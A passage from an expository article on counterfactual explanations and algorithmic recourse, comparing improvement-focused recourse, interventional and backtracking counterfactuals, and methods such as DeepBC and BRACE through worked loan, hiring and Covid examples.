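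> free of symptoms := same as "free of Covid", but reversed for 5 per cent of people

A logistic regression trained on 2,000 simulated visitors admits exactly the visitors without symptoms. If the cost function assigns 0.1 to suppressing the symptoms and 0.5 to a vaccination, the lowest-cost intervention is to take cough drops. This correctly solves Karimi and colleagues' problem but has no effect on the infection.

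Improvement-focused recourse puts Y in the place of Ŷ. For a person with input x, the method defines the improvement confidence of an action a as

> γ(a) = P(Y is favourable after a, given x)

and recommends the cheapest action whose γ(a) reaches a chosen level, such as 0.95. Only actions on causes of Y can qualify, because nothing else changes Y. The hospital would recommend vaccination.

With the full set of equations, γ(a) is specific to the individual. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is almost certainly infected, so she is probably not one of the 9 per cent for whom the first relation is reversed. Had she been vaccinated, she would have a 99.5 per cent probability of being free of Covid. If the hospital knows only the causal graph, it has to average over people who share with her every feature that the action can't affect. There are no such features here, so the average covers everybody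 and comes to 91 per cent.

A person who improves also needs the predictor's score to reflect the improvement. König and colleagues show that acting on a cause of Y leaves the relation between the features and Y intact, as long as no unobserved factor influences two variables at once. A predictor that gave correct probabilities before such an action therefore still gives them afterwards, and the average score in the group equals γ. Taking cough drops, by contrast, breaks the relation, because symptoms no longer indicate infection.

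This gives a bound on the chance of acceptance. Let t be the score that people need, and η the share of the group that reaches it. Those who pass score at most 1, and those who fail score at most t, so γ can be no larger than η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

> η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With t = 0.5, at least 90 per cent of the group are accepted when γ = 0.95, and at least 50 per cent when γ = 0.75. The individual version of γ needs a special predictor that also uses the person's earlier input and the action taken, since an ordinary predictor uses only the new input and may miss information contained in the old one.

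The assumptions are hard to meet. Someone has to know how Y fits into the causal graph, and the original data must include people like the applicant after the action. The assumptions also rule out hidden common causes, so they exclude the minivan example, where the driver's temperament affects both the choice of car and the risk.

König and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with the correct causal model. In a simulation of hiring programmers, both closest-input explanations and lowest-effort interventions called for rejected applicants to improve their GitHub profiles, which made almost none of them qualified. Improvement-focused advice was to get a degree or more experience, which made at least 93 per cent of them qualified. Across all the simulations, following improvement-focused advice took about three times as much effort as the lowest-effort intervention.

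König and colleagues also argue that gaming one model may not work on another trained on the same data. The hiring simulation supports this, since other models accepted 66 to 86 per cent of people who had followed advice to make the easiest intervention. In a larger Covid simulation, however, other models accepted at least 91 per cent of such people, and 61 to 95 per cent of those who had followed improvement-focused advice.

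### When many people follow the advice

Gaming is more likely to stop working once the model is retrained on people who have done it. König and colleagues retrained the hospital's model on 2,000 original visitors and 2,000 who came after the cough-drop advice. The new model rejects everyone who isn't vaccinated, with or without symptoms. By the equations above, only about 13 per cent of the people the first model rejected are vaccinated, so the advice stops working for the other 87 per cent.

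König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, asked when advice remains valid after such retraining. They proved that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid only if it was to change an effect of Y, such as symptoms, or if an effect of Y influenced who received advice or what the advice was.

The second problem can make even sensible advice fail. Suppose that 45 per cent of people without a degree are qualified for a job, and 55 per cent of those with one. Among people without a degree, the qualified are active on GitHub and the unqualified are not, while everyone with a degree is active. The employer rejects people without GitHub activity and advises them to get a degree. These people are all unqualified, and a degree qualifies only 18 per cent of them. When they reapply, they look exactly like other graduates and lower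 the share of graduates who are qualified. If they make up just 20 per cent of the new training data, the retrained model rejects all graduates, including those who had a degree from the start. The graph-only version of improvement-focused recourse could recommend the degree because it uses the average of 55 per cent, whereas the individual version would use the 18 per cent.

Retraining does not undermine advice that avoids effects of Y if the relevant noise terms are drawn afresh between the two applications. The same holds if the noise terms stay the same and their combined influence can be recovered from the observed features, as with linear equations and additive noise. In tests on five kinds of simulated equations and on college grades, the acceptance rate for improvement-focused advice held steady after retraining. For the other two methods, acceptance in the college data fell by nearly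 80 per cent. The researchers had set the costs so that those methods would recommend changing effects, so the tests show how severe the problem can be but do not measure how common it is.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the predictor and the advice together. In each round, people act on the current advice, their features and outcomes change through a known linear causal model, and the lender fits a new linear predictor. If people's responses are weak enough, the process settles on a predictor that further retraining doesn't change. Jabbari's *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026) shows that when places are limited, the score needed for acceptance rises if many people improve theirs, even without retraining.

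Karimi and colleagues reuse the noise terms from an individual's first application, but Plečko and colleagues point out that these may change before the second. A student who retakes an exam has the same ability but may have slept better. The loan applicant's noise term of 2,500 might come from a low rent that continues or from a gift that won't recur. If the term is drawn afresh from its bell curve, a salary of 85,000 is enough only when the new value is at least 2,500, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. A salary of 90,000 would give an even chance, and 95,000 about 84 per cent. The exact answer of 85,000 therefore describes what would have happened last time, and it predicts the next result only if the applicant's circumstances persist. The causal graph may also be uncertain, and *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) notes that fully robust recourse can then be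 impossible.

### Explanations that are not advice

Defenders of closest-input explanations can accept all these proofs and reply that they concern a different task. A rejected loan applicant might ask which profile would have received the loan, or which actions would have produced that profile. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) separate these questions in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, and only the second requires a causal model of the features. The critics largely agree. Karimi and colleagues still recommend closest-input explanations for checking a predictor's fairness and robustness, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes them as mainly useful for auditing and debugging when there is no causal model.

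Improvement-focused advice can hinder someone who wants to contest a decision. König and colleagues imagine a person who is refused entry to an event because the predictor associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated would hide the reason, whereas "Had your country of origin been different, your predicted risk would have been lower" reveals it, although nobody can act on it. They therefore suggest that institutions provide both kinds of information but guarantee results only for the advice that improves Y. A bank that guarantees a loan to anyone who games its predictor has committed itself to wrong decisions. They add that gaming may be justified if the predictor's task is itself morally questionable.

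This reply holds when people use closest-input explanations to understand or contest a decision, but not when they use them to decide what to change before applying again. Wachter and colleagues hoped the explanations would help with that too.

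## Two formal meanings of a counterfactual: changed laws or changed circumstances

"Had the applicant's savings been 30,000" can describe two different situations. In one, a relative pays 5,000 into the account and the salary stays at 75,000. This is the interventional reading, which the proofs about acting on an explanation use. In the other, the applicant has saved 30,000 in the ordinary way and probably earns more than 75,000. This is the backtracking reading, in which every equation still holds and the difference comes from earlier causes. Philosophers debated these readings long before anyone used them to explain a predictor.

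### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, describes two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. If he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is normally generous, would help. Each conclusion sounds right when we follow the argument for it, but they can't both be true. Lewis thought that context settles which one a speaker means. He took the standard answer to be that Jack would refuse. He considered the other, "backtracking" answer a special one, which people often signal with the words "would have to have been".

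The standard answer runs into trouble if the world is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the problem with someone who did not blink at a certain moment. Three assumptions about this person seem natural:

- *Past*: if the person had blinked, some early stretch of history would still have been exactly as it was.
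- *Laws*: if the person had blinked, the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
- *Closure*: whatever follows from things that would have been true would have been true as well.

Under determinism, the early history and the laws together entail that the person did not blink. The three assumptions therefore imply that if the person had blinked, the person would not have blinked, so we must reject at least one of the assumptions.

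Lewis gave up *Laws*. On his view, history would have run exactly as it did until just before the blink, when a "small miracle", a local violation of the laws somewhere in the person's head, would have caused it. Pearl took a similar approach, replacing Lewis's miracles with what he called "principled minisurgeries" on the equations. Lewis ranked possible worlds by their overall similarity to ours and hoped that the ranking would make later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases the ranking fails to do this. Pearl's approach has the practical advantage of avoiding this problem, because its equations have a direction from the start, but whoever writes them has to know that direction.

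Dorr gives up *Past* instead, as do the philosophers Barry Loewer and Michael Esfeld. Lewis had objected that small differences tend to grow, so a lawful history that leads to a blink might have to differ a great deal from ours long before the blink. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories of physics, later states depend continuously on earlier ones. A history whose initial state is close enough to the actual one therefore stays as close to ours as one likes for any given finite time. The past would have differed all the way back, but the differences would have been too small to matter until shortly before the blink.

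*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) counts Dorr among the supporters of backtracking. That is true of his view of the laws, but his argument gives little support to backtracking in explanations. Like Lewis, he explicitly sets aside the special backtracking reading, and he wants to preserve our habit of holding known history fixed. On his view, Jim and Jack would still have quarrelled. Similarly, a microscopic difference in the past gives no reason to think that an applicant with more savings would have had a higher salary.

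Woodward thinks backtracking counterfactuals suit questions about how the past would have had to differ for the present to be different, as in diagnosis, while non-backtracking ones suit questions about whether one thing causes another. He writes that the two kinds "are just different, with different truth conditions". Holguín and Teitel go further in *On the plurality of counterfactuals* and argue that the whole debate about miracles ignores how much a counterfactual's meaning depends on context.

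Some philosophers have tried to avoid choosing between changed laws and changed circumstances. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. *Special-science counterfactuals* proposes that the world may be indeterministic at the level that sciences such as economics describe, even if its fundamental physics is deterministic. A person could then have chosen differently without a miracle. This proposal doesn't help with a structural causal model, which is deterministic by construction once the noise terms have values. For the applicant's savings to be different, either the savings equation or a noise term has to change.

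### The same equations with new noise terms

Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the first general formal account of backtracking in structural causal models. They use a firing squad to show how backtracking differs from intervention. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. Given that all of this happened, the question is whether the prisoner would have died if the first rifleman had not fired. Under the interventional reading, the first rifleman disobeys or his rifle jams, but the second still fires and the prisoner dies. Under the backtracking reading, everyone follows orders as the equations require, so the court cannot have ordered the execution, and the prisoner lives.

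In that case the equations leave only one alternative. Usually there are many, as in their main example:

> X := U_X
> Y := X + U_Y
> Z := X + Y + U_Z

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We observe (X, Y, Z) = (1, 2, 2), so the noise terms (U_X, U_Y, U_Z) are (1, 1, −1). What would X and Z have been if Y had been 3?

An intervention replaces the equation for Y by Y := 3. X stays at 1, and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Backtracking keeps the equation for Y, so the new noise terms, marked with a star, must satisfy U_X* + U_Y* = 3. Infinitely many pairs do:

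| Change | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the equation for Y | 1 | 3 |
| Raise U_Y from 1 to 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Raise U_X from 1 to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Raise U_X and U_Y to 1.5 each | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Change only U_Z | impossible, since Y stays at 2 | |

Changing only Y's own noise term gives the same values as the intervention, because neither change affects anything upstream of Y. The two readings give different values when a higher Y is partly due to a higher X, which also raises Z directly.

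To choose among these alternatives, the modeller has to supply a *backtracking conditional*, written P_B(U* | U). For every setting of the actual noise terms, it gives a probability distribution over the counterfactual ones. The computation then has three steps:

1. *Cross-world abduction*: start from the joint distribution P(U) · P_B(U* | U) over pairs of actual and counterfactual noise terms, and keep only the pairs that agree with both the observation and the antecedent.
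2. *Marginalisation*: sum over the actual noise terms, which leaves a distribution over the counterfactual ones.
3. *Prediction*: put the counterfactual noise terms through the unchanged equations.

Suppose the conditional is a bell curve around each actual noise term, with variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z². For the antecedent Y = 3, the steps give

> mean of X* = 1 + σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_Y²)
> mean of Z* = 3 + σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_Y²)

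If the two noise terms have equal variances, they share the change equally and the means are 1.5 and 3.5. The means approach the interventional answer (1, 3) if U_X can hardly change, and approach (2, 4) if U_Y can hardly change.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest three sensible properties for the conditional. The actual noise terms should be the most likely ones, going from one world to the other should be as likely as going back, and each noise term should change independently of the others. Any conditional proportional to exp(−d(u*, u)), where d is a distance between the noise terms, has the first two properties. It also has the third if d is a sum of distances, one for each noise term. Many conditionals therefore have all three properties. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also allow the modeller to drop the preference for closeness and draw the new noise terms from the population, whatever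 the actual ones were. In the example, the mean of Z* then rises from 3.5 to 4.5, because the calculation no longer uses the actual value of U_Z, which was −1.

Backtracking can also fail to give an answer, even though an intervention can always impose the antecedent. If the equation for Y is Y := X, no choice of noise terms makes Y differ from X, so backtracking can't evaluate a counterfactual in which they differ. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined approach that adds a switch to each equation. In one position the variable follows its equation, and in any other it takes a value set from outside. The backtracking conditional then includes the switches, so the modeller can specify whether a disobedient rifleman is more or less plausible than a merciful court.

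Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, control backtracking by choosing which facts to hold fixed. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. If the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle would have survived without Billy's throw. His throw then counts as a cause of the shattering, although it did nothing to the bottle. Holding the actual background conditions fixed avoids this result, because Suzy still throws.

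Backtracking counterfactuals are therefore a poor guide to what causes what. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that they depend only on the overall function from noise terms to variables, not on the individual equations that produce it. Consider three models in which X and Y always equal a single noise term U. In the first, X causes Y; in the second, Y causes X; in the third, U causes both directly. With the same distribution for U and the same backtracking conditional, all three models give the same backtracking counterfactuals.

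This helps people who don't know the individual equations, because they need less causal knowledge to answer the question. But it also limits how they can use the answer. "Had there been no fever, there would have been no infection" can be sound medical reasoning, yet it is not a reason to treat the infection with a pill that lowers the temperature.

### Backtracking only when necessary

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, object that full backtracking allows unnecessary changes. In the three-variable example, U_Z* can differ from −1 even though U_Z has no effect on Y. Even if we ask what would have happened had Y been 2, its actual value, the bell-curve conditional centres X* on its actual value of 1 but X* can take other values. Reporting only the most likely world, which in this case is the actual one, avoids such changes.

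Their objection to measuring distance between noise terms is harder to answer. Data do not fix the scale of a noise term, so we could equally write Y := X + 10 · V_Y, where V_Y has a standard deviation of 0.1, without changing how X and Y behave. But if the modeller gives every noise term the same variance in the backtracking conditional, a small change in V_Y is now enough to raise Y, and the most likely X for the antecedent Y = 3 falls from 1.5 to about 1.01. Measuring each change relative to the noise term's spread would remove this discrepancy, but the modeller would still have to justify the measure.

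Hao and colleagues' own method starts from interventions and backtracks only when necessary. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and a passenger, Tom, falls and injures another passenger, Jerry. If Tom had stood still, Jerry would have been unhurt. But hardly anyone stands still when a bus brakes that hard, so a model trained on real journeys has no data to learn what would happen next from. A more natural way for Tom to stay on his feet is for the bus to slow down gradually.

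To find such an alternative, the method searches over the variable A that is supposed to change and everything upstream of it:

> minimise the distance between the actual and new values of A and its causes
> subject to A = a*, and every one of these values being natural given its own direct causes

A value counts as natural if it is outside the extreme tails of its distribution, meaning that the probability of a value at or below it is between ε and 1 − ε for some small ε. The method then intervenes on A and any causes whose values had to change, and computes the effects in the usual way. If changing A alone is natural enough, the result is the ordinary interventional counterfactual.

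The three-variable example shows how ε works. With X = 1, Y = 3 lies two standard deviations above the value predicted from X, and only about 2.3 per cent of cases lie higher. If ε is 0.0001, this is natural enough, and the answer is (1, 3). If ε is 0.05, X has to rise to about 1.36 to make Y = 3 natural enough, and Z becomes about 3.36. If ε is 0.1, there is no answer, because any X large enough to make Y natural would itself be unnatural. The threshold therefore affects the answer as much as a backtracking conditional would, though Hao and colleagues avoid the problem of scale for the noise terms by measuring distance on observed variables.

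They tested the method with generative models that learned the equations from data. In one simulation with three variables, they changed the second and predicted the third. The average error was 0.297 for plain interventions and 0.114 for natural counterfactuals. The advantage was larger when the causal relations between variables were stronger, since strong relations make more interventions unnatural. In a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they changed the intensity of the strokes, which depends on their thickness. With one version of the method, 5,841 of the changes were natural without backtracking. Changing the thickness as well made another 3,064 natural, and most of the rest had no natural solution that the method could find.

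These results show that a learned model is more reliable close to its training data, but not that the method answers the original question better, because the two errors concern different imagined changes. If Jerry wants to know whether a handrail for Tom would have prevented the injury, learning what would have happened on a gentler bus ride doesn't help him. Part of the improvement also comes from leaving out hard cases. When the changed variable has no causes in the model, the method has nothing to backtrack to, and Hao and colleagues attribute the lower error to excluding unnatural values. They present the method as useful for some purposes, and accept that correctly computed interventional counterfactuals are better for judging the effects of actions.

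### Naming what may vary

In October 2026, de Aguas and Jullum proposed a more direct limit, which they call *scope-restricted backtracking*. The modeller names a set of noise terms, the *scope*, that may differ between the actual and the counterfactual world. All the others keep their actual values. If e stands for the noise terms in the scope and ē for the rest, the backtracking conditional becomes

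> P_B(e*, ē* | e, ē) = K(e* | e, ē) if ē* = ē, and 0 otherwise

where K describes how plausible each change within the scope is. (For continuous noise terms, the formula refers to densities, with all the probability on ē* = ē.) If the scope contains every noise term, this is full backtracking. If it is empty, nothing changes.

In the three-variable example, the scope {U_Y} gives (1, 3) and the scope {U_X} gives (2, 4). The scope {U_X, U_Y} gives a distribution around (1.5, 3.5) if the variances are equal. This distribution has the same average as under full backtracking, but without the irrelevant changes in U_Z, so the variance of Z* falls from 1.5 to 0.5 if all the variances are 1. The scope {U_Z} makes the antecedent impossible. De Aguas and Jullum also prove that adding noise terms to a scope never makes a possible antecedent impossible, provided that K for the larger scope allows every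 change that K for the smaller scope allowed.

The scope restricts which noise terms may change, but it does not directly restrict the features. If only the noise in a person's education may vary, their occupation can still change because their education did. Keeping a feature such as age fixed therefore requires considering the noise terms of everything that affects it. A hard limit is easier to state and criticise than a long list of variances, but the modeller still has to choose K. De Aguas and Jullum stress that observational data do not determine K, and they recommend reporting how the answer changes with it.

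### Diagnosis and advice

To explain a prediction, von Kügelgen and colleagues reverse the direction of the question. The antecedent is now the output that the person would have liked, and the explanation is the input that would most likely have accompanied it:

> x* that maximises P_B(x* | Ŷ* = y*, actual x, actual Ŷ)

For the loan applicant, we can write the bank's formula in terms of the noise terms. Salary is U₁ and savings are 0.3 × U₁ + U₂, so the bank grants the loan if

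> 2.5 × U₁ + 5 × U₂ ≥ 225,000

The actual noise terms are 75,000 and 2,500, which gives 200,000. Suppose the backtracking conditional uses bell curves with standard deviations of 10,000 for U₁ and 2,500 for U₂. The scope then determines the explanation:

| Scope | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| U₁ only | 85,000 | 28,000 |
| U₂ only | 75,000 | 30,000 |
| U₁ and U₂ | 83,000 | 28,400 |

The explanations that vary only one noise term match the interventional results for the raise and the extra savings. When both noise terms may vary, the most likely successful applicant earns 8,000 more and also saves 1,000 more than the higher salary would predict. If the standard deviations were equal, the last row would instead show a salary of 77,000 and savings of 29,600.

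The last row makes sense as a diagnosis, because it describes the person most like the applicant, by the chosen standard, who would have received the loan. It is easy to misread as advice. If the applicant gets the raise of 8,000 and keeps saving as before, savings reach only 27,400, the bank's formula gives 220,000, and the bank refuses again. Of the 3,400 in additional savings, 2,400 would follow from the raise and 1,000 would take a separate effort, but the explanation doesn't distinguish them.

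Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that advice requires the interventional reading, but they recommend backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision. They point out that a method for tracing the causes of outliers already uses backtracking. It keeps the equations and redraws some of the noise terms to find which ones made the event so extreme.

De Aguas and Jullum ask when a diagnosis of this kind can also describe something that one could do. They look for a *policy*, a rule that observes some variables and then assigns new values to others. The variables that receive new values form the *frontier*. A policy gives the same distribution over explanations as the backtracking query if two conditions hold:

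- Setting the frontier to its new values, in otherwise actual circumstances, reproduces both the explanatory features and the outcome that backtracking gives.
- Among cases that look the same to the policy, the new value that backtracking selects reveals nothing more about how a case would respond to that value.

In the three-variable example, suppose the scope is {U_X} and we want to explain Z by X. Taking Y as the frontier fails the condition that the outcome must be reproduced, because setting Y to 3 leaves X at 1 and gives Z = 3 instead of 4. Taking X as the frontier works, since setting X to 2 gives Y = 3 and Z = 4.

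The condition about responses can fail even when the frontier is right. De Aguas and Jullum construct a case that we can read as being about a medicine. Nobody has taken it and nobody has recovered. Half the patients would recover if they took it, but they look identical to the half who would not. Suppose the backtracking rule changes the noise terms so that exactly the patients who would respond take the medicine. Then everyone who takes it recovers. A policy based only on the observed variables can give the medicine to half the patients, but it can't pick out those who would respond, so only half of those who take it recover. The backtracking query therefore describes a world that no such policy could bring about.

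Explanations of a predictor avoid both problems if the frontier contains all its features, because the new feature values then determine the output, whatever else is true of the person. So one can always rewrite such an explanation as a policy on the features. For the loan applicant, the policy would set the salary to 83,000 and the savings to 28,400, and the bank would approve the loan. De Aguas and Jullum add that a policy counts as recourse only if the person can actually change all the features in the frontier and the change has the desired effect. Anyone applying the policy must also have the information it uses before acting. A policy that sets someone's education and working hours to arbitrary values passes the mathematical test but may be useless to that person.

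The case for backtracking is weaker when someone wants to contest a decision. An applicant who suspects that the bank penalises a particular postcode needs to know what the predictor does when only the postcode changes. A backtracking explanation may also change income and savings, because they tend to differ between postcodes, and this would hide the postcode's own effect. A closest-input search, or running the predictor again with another postcode, gives a clearer answer.

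Keeping the equations may also rule out few inputs, or none. A salary of 85,000 with unchanged savings of 25,000 still satisfies the savings equation if the noise term changes, although a raise would not produce that combination for this applicant. When every mechanism is invertible and its noise term can take any value, the equations alone exclude no input, because some setting of the noise terms produces each one, including whatever a closest-input search returns. The explanation then depends on which changes in the noise terms the modeller treats as close.

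## What causal compliance requires: the deep backtracking method and its conditions

Kladny and colleagues developed the backtracking reading into a method that works with neural networks, called deep backtracking counterfactuals (DeepBC). They describe its results as causally compliant because every counterfactual satisfies the equations of the causal model. For tabular data, this condition often restricts the counterfactuals much less than the term suggests. What makes a DeepBC explanation causal is mostly how the method measures closeness and what else the modeller assumes.

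### From noise terms to a counterfactual

DeepBC starts with a known causal graph and trains one neural network for each equation. For single numbers such as a salary, the network is a *normalizing flow*, a chain of simple, reversible functions. For images it is a *variational autoencoder*. Its encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an image. The decoder reverses the encoder only approximately, but Kladny and colleagues treat the reversal as exact. In both networks the noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because each equation has its own network, the modeller can replace one equation and keep the rest, for instance if people start saving a larger share of their salary.

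The method then has three steps:

1. Run the equations backwards to recover the actual noise terms u from the actual features x.
2. Find the noise terms u′ closest to u that make the antecedent true.
3. Put u′ through the unchanged equations to get the counterfactual features.

Let F be the function that computes all variables from the noise terms, and F_S the part of it that computes the variables in the antecedent. If x*_S stands for the values they should take, the second step is

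> minimise over u′: d₁(u′₁, u₁) + … + dₙ(u′ₙ, uₙ)
> subject to F_S(u′) = x*_S, where u = F⁻¹(x)

This counterfactual is the most likely one if the backtracking conditional, the modeller's rule for which noise terms count as close, is proportional to exp(−d₁ − … − dₙ). Computing it is far easier than applying the general account by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which averages over every set of noise terms that could have produced the observation. With invertible mechanisms, there is only one such set.

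For the loan applicant, we can add the bank's score to the model as a variable, with the equation score := salary + 5 × savings. The antecedent is a score of 225,000. (DeepBC needs smooth functions, so the score is easier to use than a yes or no.) In terms of the noise, the score is 2.5 × U₁ + 5 × U₂. If the distance is squared and every dollar of noise has the same weight, the problem becomes

> minimise (U₁′ − 75,000)² + (U₂′ − 2,500)²
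> subject to 2.5 × U₁′ + 5 × U₂′ = 225,000

The shortest path from a point to a line is perpendicular to the line, so the changes in U₁ and U₂ must be in the ratio 2.5 to 5. U₁ rises by 2,000 and U₂ by 4,000, which makes the salary 77,000 and the savings 0.3 × 77,000 + 6,500 = 29,600.

A closest-input search with squared dollar distance changes the features themselves in the ratio 1 to 5, because those are their coefficients in the bank's formula:

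| Method | Salary | Savings | Noise term in savings | Distance between features | Distance between noise terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest input | 75,962 | 29,808 | 7,019 | 4,903 | 4,620 |
| DeepBC | 77,000 | 29,600 | 6,500 | 5,016 | 4,472 |

DeepBC raises the salary by more because, in the causal model, an extra dollar of U₁ also adds 30 cents to the savings, so that dollar is worth 2.5 points instead of 1. Each method does best by its own measure of distance, and here the two answers are quite similar.

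### How the search works

With neural networks for equations, nobody can solve the problem by geometry. Like Wachter and colleagues, Kladny and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty for missing it:

> L(u′) = d₁(u′₁, u₁) + … + dₙ(u′ₙ, uₙ) + λ · ‖F_S(u′) − x*_S‖²

They then approximate F_S near the current guess ū by a straight-line function:

> F_S(u′) ≈ F_S(ū) + J(u′ − ū)

J is the matrix of slopes, which gives the change in each antecedent variable per unit of each noise term. If the distances are squared, with weights that form the diagonal of a matrix W, the approximate problem has an exact solution:

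> new u′ = (W + λJᵀJ)⁻¹ (Wu + λJᵀ(x*_S + Jū − F_S(ū)))

The algorithm takes this as its next guess and repeats. In Kladny and colleagues' tests, about five rounds were enough, while the speed of a standard gradient method depended heavily on its learning rate. Each round involves inverting a matrix with one row per noise term, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of terms. The researchers' largest model had 516 noise terms.

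In the loan example, J is (2.5, 5), and one round is enough because the equations are linear. With λ = 1, the score is 775 short of the threshold. With λ = 1,000, the value used in most of the experiments, it is 0.80 short. A strict bank would still refuse the loan, so in practice one would aim slightly above the threshold.

Equal dollar weights keep the arithmetic simple, but DeepBC's networks scale every noise term to a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviations are again 10,000 for U₁ and 2,500 for U₂, this scaling gives the same salary of 83,000 and savings of 28,400 as before. The modeller can also give a larger weight to a noise term they consider more stable, such as one that reflects a long lease at a low rent.

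A sparse variant changes only a fixed number of noise terms. It solves the full problem, picks the terms that changed most, and solves again with the others held at their actual values. If only one term may change, the applicant's counterfactual depends on how the noise terms are scaled. With equal dollar weights, only U₂ changes and the salary stays the same, while with standardised noise, only U₁ changes and the savings rise with the salary.

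Another variant produces many counterfactuals instead of the most likely one. It repeatedly takes a small step downhill and adds a random push:

> u′ ← u′ − η∇L(u′) + √(2η) · b

Here η is the step size, ∇L is the slope of L, and b is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve. After enough steps, the values of u′ follow a distribution proportional to exp(−L). For the applicant with standardised noise, the sampled salaries would centre on 83,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,200, and savings would make up the rest of the score.

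The published runs were probably too short to show the full variety of counterfactuals the method allows. They took 1,000 steps from the most likely counterfactual. Kladny and colleagues used a step size of 0.00001 for one set of samples and 0.0001 for another. The update formula implies that the smaller step size produces only about 4 per cent of the intended variance in directions that the antecedent leaves free, and the larger about half.

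### Explaining the outcome or explaining the prediction

Wachter and colleagues' method is a special case of DeepBC. Suppose the causal model has only two variables, the whole input X := f_X(U_X) and the prediction Ŷ := f(X), and the prediction has no noise of its own. DeepBC then solves

> minimise d(f_X⁻¹(x′), f_X⁻¹(x)) subject to f(x′) = y′

If X equals its noise term, the deep backtracking problem is the same as the closest-input problem. Closest-input explanations are therefore backtracking counterfactuals in a causal model where no feature affects another, an assumption that Wachter and colleagues acknowledged as naive. If f_X is a generative network for images, the search measures distance in the network's compressed representation, which may not separate one cause from another.

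DeepBC in its general form models the world rather than a predictor, and its antecedent can be any variable or group of variables, including the real outcome Y. It explains a predictor only if the modeller adds Ŷ as an effect of the inputs and uses it as the antecedent, as we did with the bank's score.

Take an illness whose severity raises a patient's temperature, with both on a standardised scale:

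> severity := U₁
> temperature := severity + U₂

A predictor uses the temperature as its estimate of the severity. If the illness had been one unit milder, U₁ would be one unit lower and U₂ would be unchanged, so the temperature would fall by one unit. If the predictor's estimate had been one unit lower, U₁ and U₂ would each be half a unit lower. The patient would then be only half a unit less ill, and would also react to the illness with less fever.

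A real outcome usually has a noise term too. If a loan applicant defaults after losing a job, then in the closest world where the applicant repays, they may have the same salary and savings but better luck. That can explain the default well, but it gives no information about the bank's model.

### Why the equations alone exclude nothing

Kladny and colleagues write that DeepBC retains the causal laws by construction, whatever backtracking conditional the modeller chooses. This is correct, but any method that returns an input also retains them if the mechanisms are invertible and the noise is unrestricted.

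To see this, take any input x′, such as the result of a closest-input search. For each feature, run its equation backwards to find the noise term that would produce its value from the values of its causes in x′:

> u′ᵢ = fᵢ⁻¹(values of the direct causes in x′, x′ᵢ)

Putting these noise terms through the equations gives x′ again, so requiring a counterfactual to satisfy the equations removes no candidates. For example, an applicant with a salary of 20,000 and savings of 41,000 would get the loan. This applicant satisfies the savings equation with a noise term of 35,000, even though that is 14 standard deviations above average and we would never expect to meet such a person.

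This is an inference from the definitions. Kladny and colleagues do not state it, but their formulas agree with it. When they write the objective in terms of features, the antecedent is the only constraint left.

Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025) prove a theorem in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* that supports the same conclusion. If the mechanisms are invertible, the interventional counterfactual is always one of the possible backtracking counterfactuals. To prove this, they run the original equations backwards from the result of the intervention to find its noise terms. With these noise terms, the original equations produce the same result without any intervention. The argument works for any input, whether or not it came from an intervention.

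The theorem does not imply that the interventional answer is the closest one. If the antecedent is savings of 30,000, an intervention leaves the salary at 75,000, whereas DeepBC gives 76,376 with equal dollar weights and 84,836 with standardised noise.

The method that Fatemi and colleagues propose makes the weakness of the equations easy to see. They call it BRACE, for Backtracking Recourse and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations, and it solves

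> minimise d_X(x, x′) + λ · d_U(u, u′)
> subject to h(x′) = y′, x′ = F(u′) and x = F(u)

where h is the predictor, d_X the distance between features, d_U the distance between noise terms, and λ the weight on the latter. If λ is 0, the equation x′ = F(u′) is still there, yet the problem is the same as Wachter and colleagues'. Fatemi and colleagues accept this and say that such solutions lack causal consistency. But then the consistency cannot come from satisfying the equations, since the solutions at λ = 0 satisfy them as well.

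They also criticise closest-input search because it may suggest a lower age together with more education, which they say violates causal relationships. But in an invertible model with unrestricted noise, some setting of the noise terms produces that combination. The suggestion is useless because people can't get younger, which is a limit on how things can change over time that a modeller has to add as a separate rule.

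### Measuring distance in the noise

If the equations exclude nothing, distance determines which input is chosen. Kladny and colleagues in effect acknowledge this in their experiments. They measure causal compliance as the average distance between the actual and counterfactual noise terms, so compliance becomes a matter of degree. In the loan example, DeepBC's distance is about 3 per cent smaller than that of the closest input. DeepBC is almost bound to score best on this measure because it minimises nearly the same quantity.

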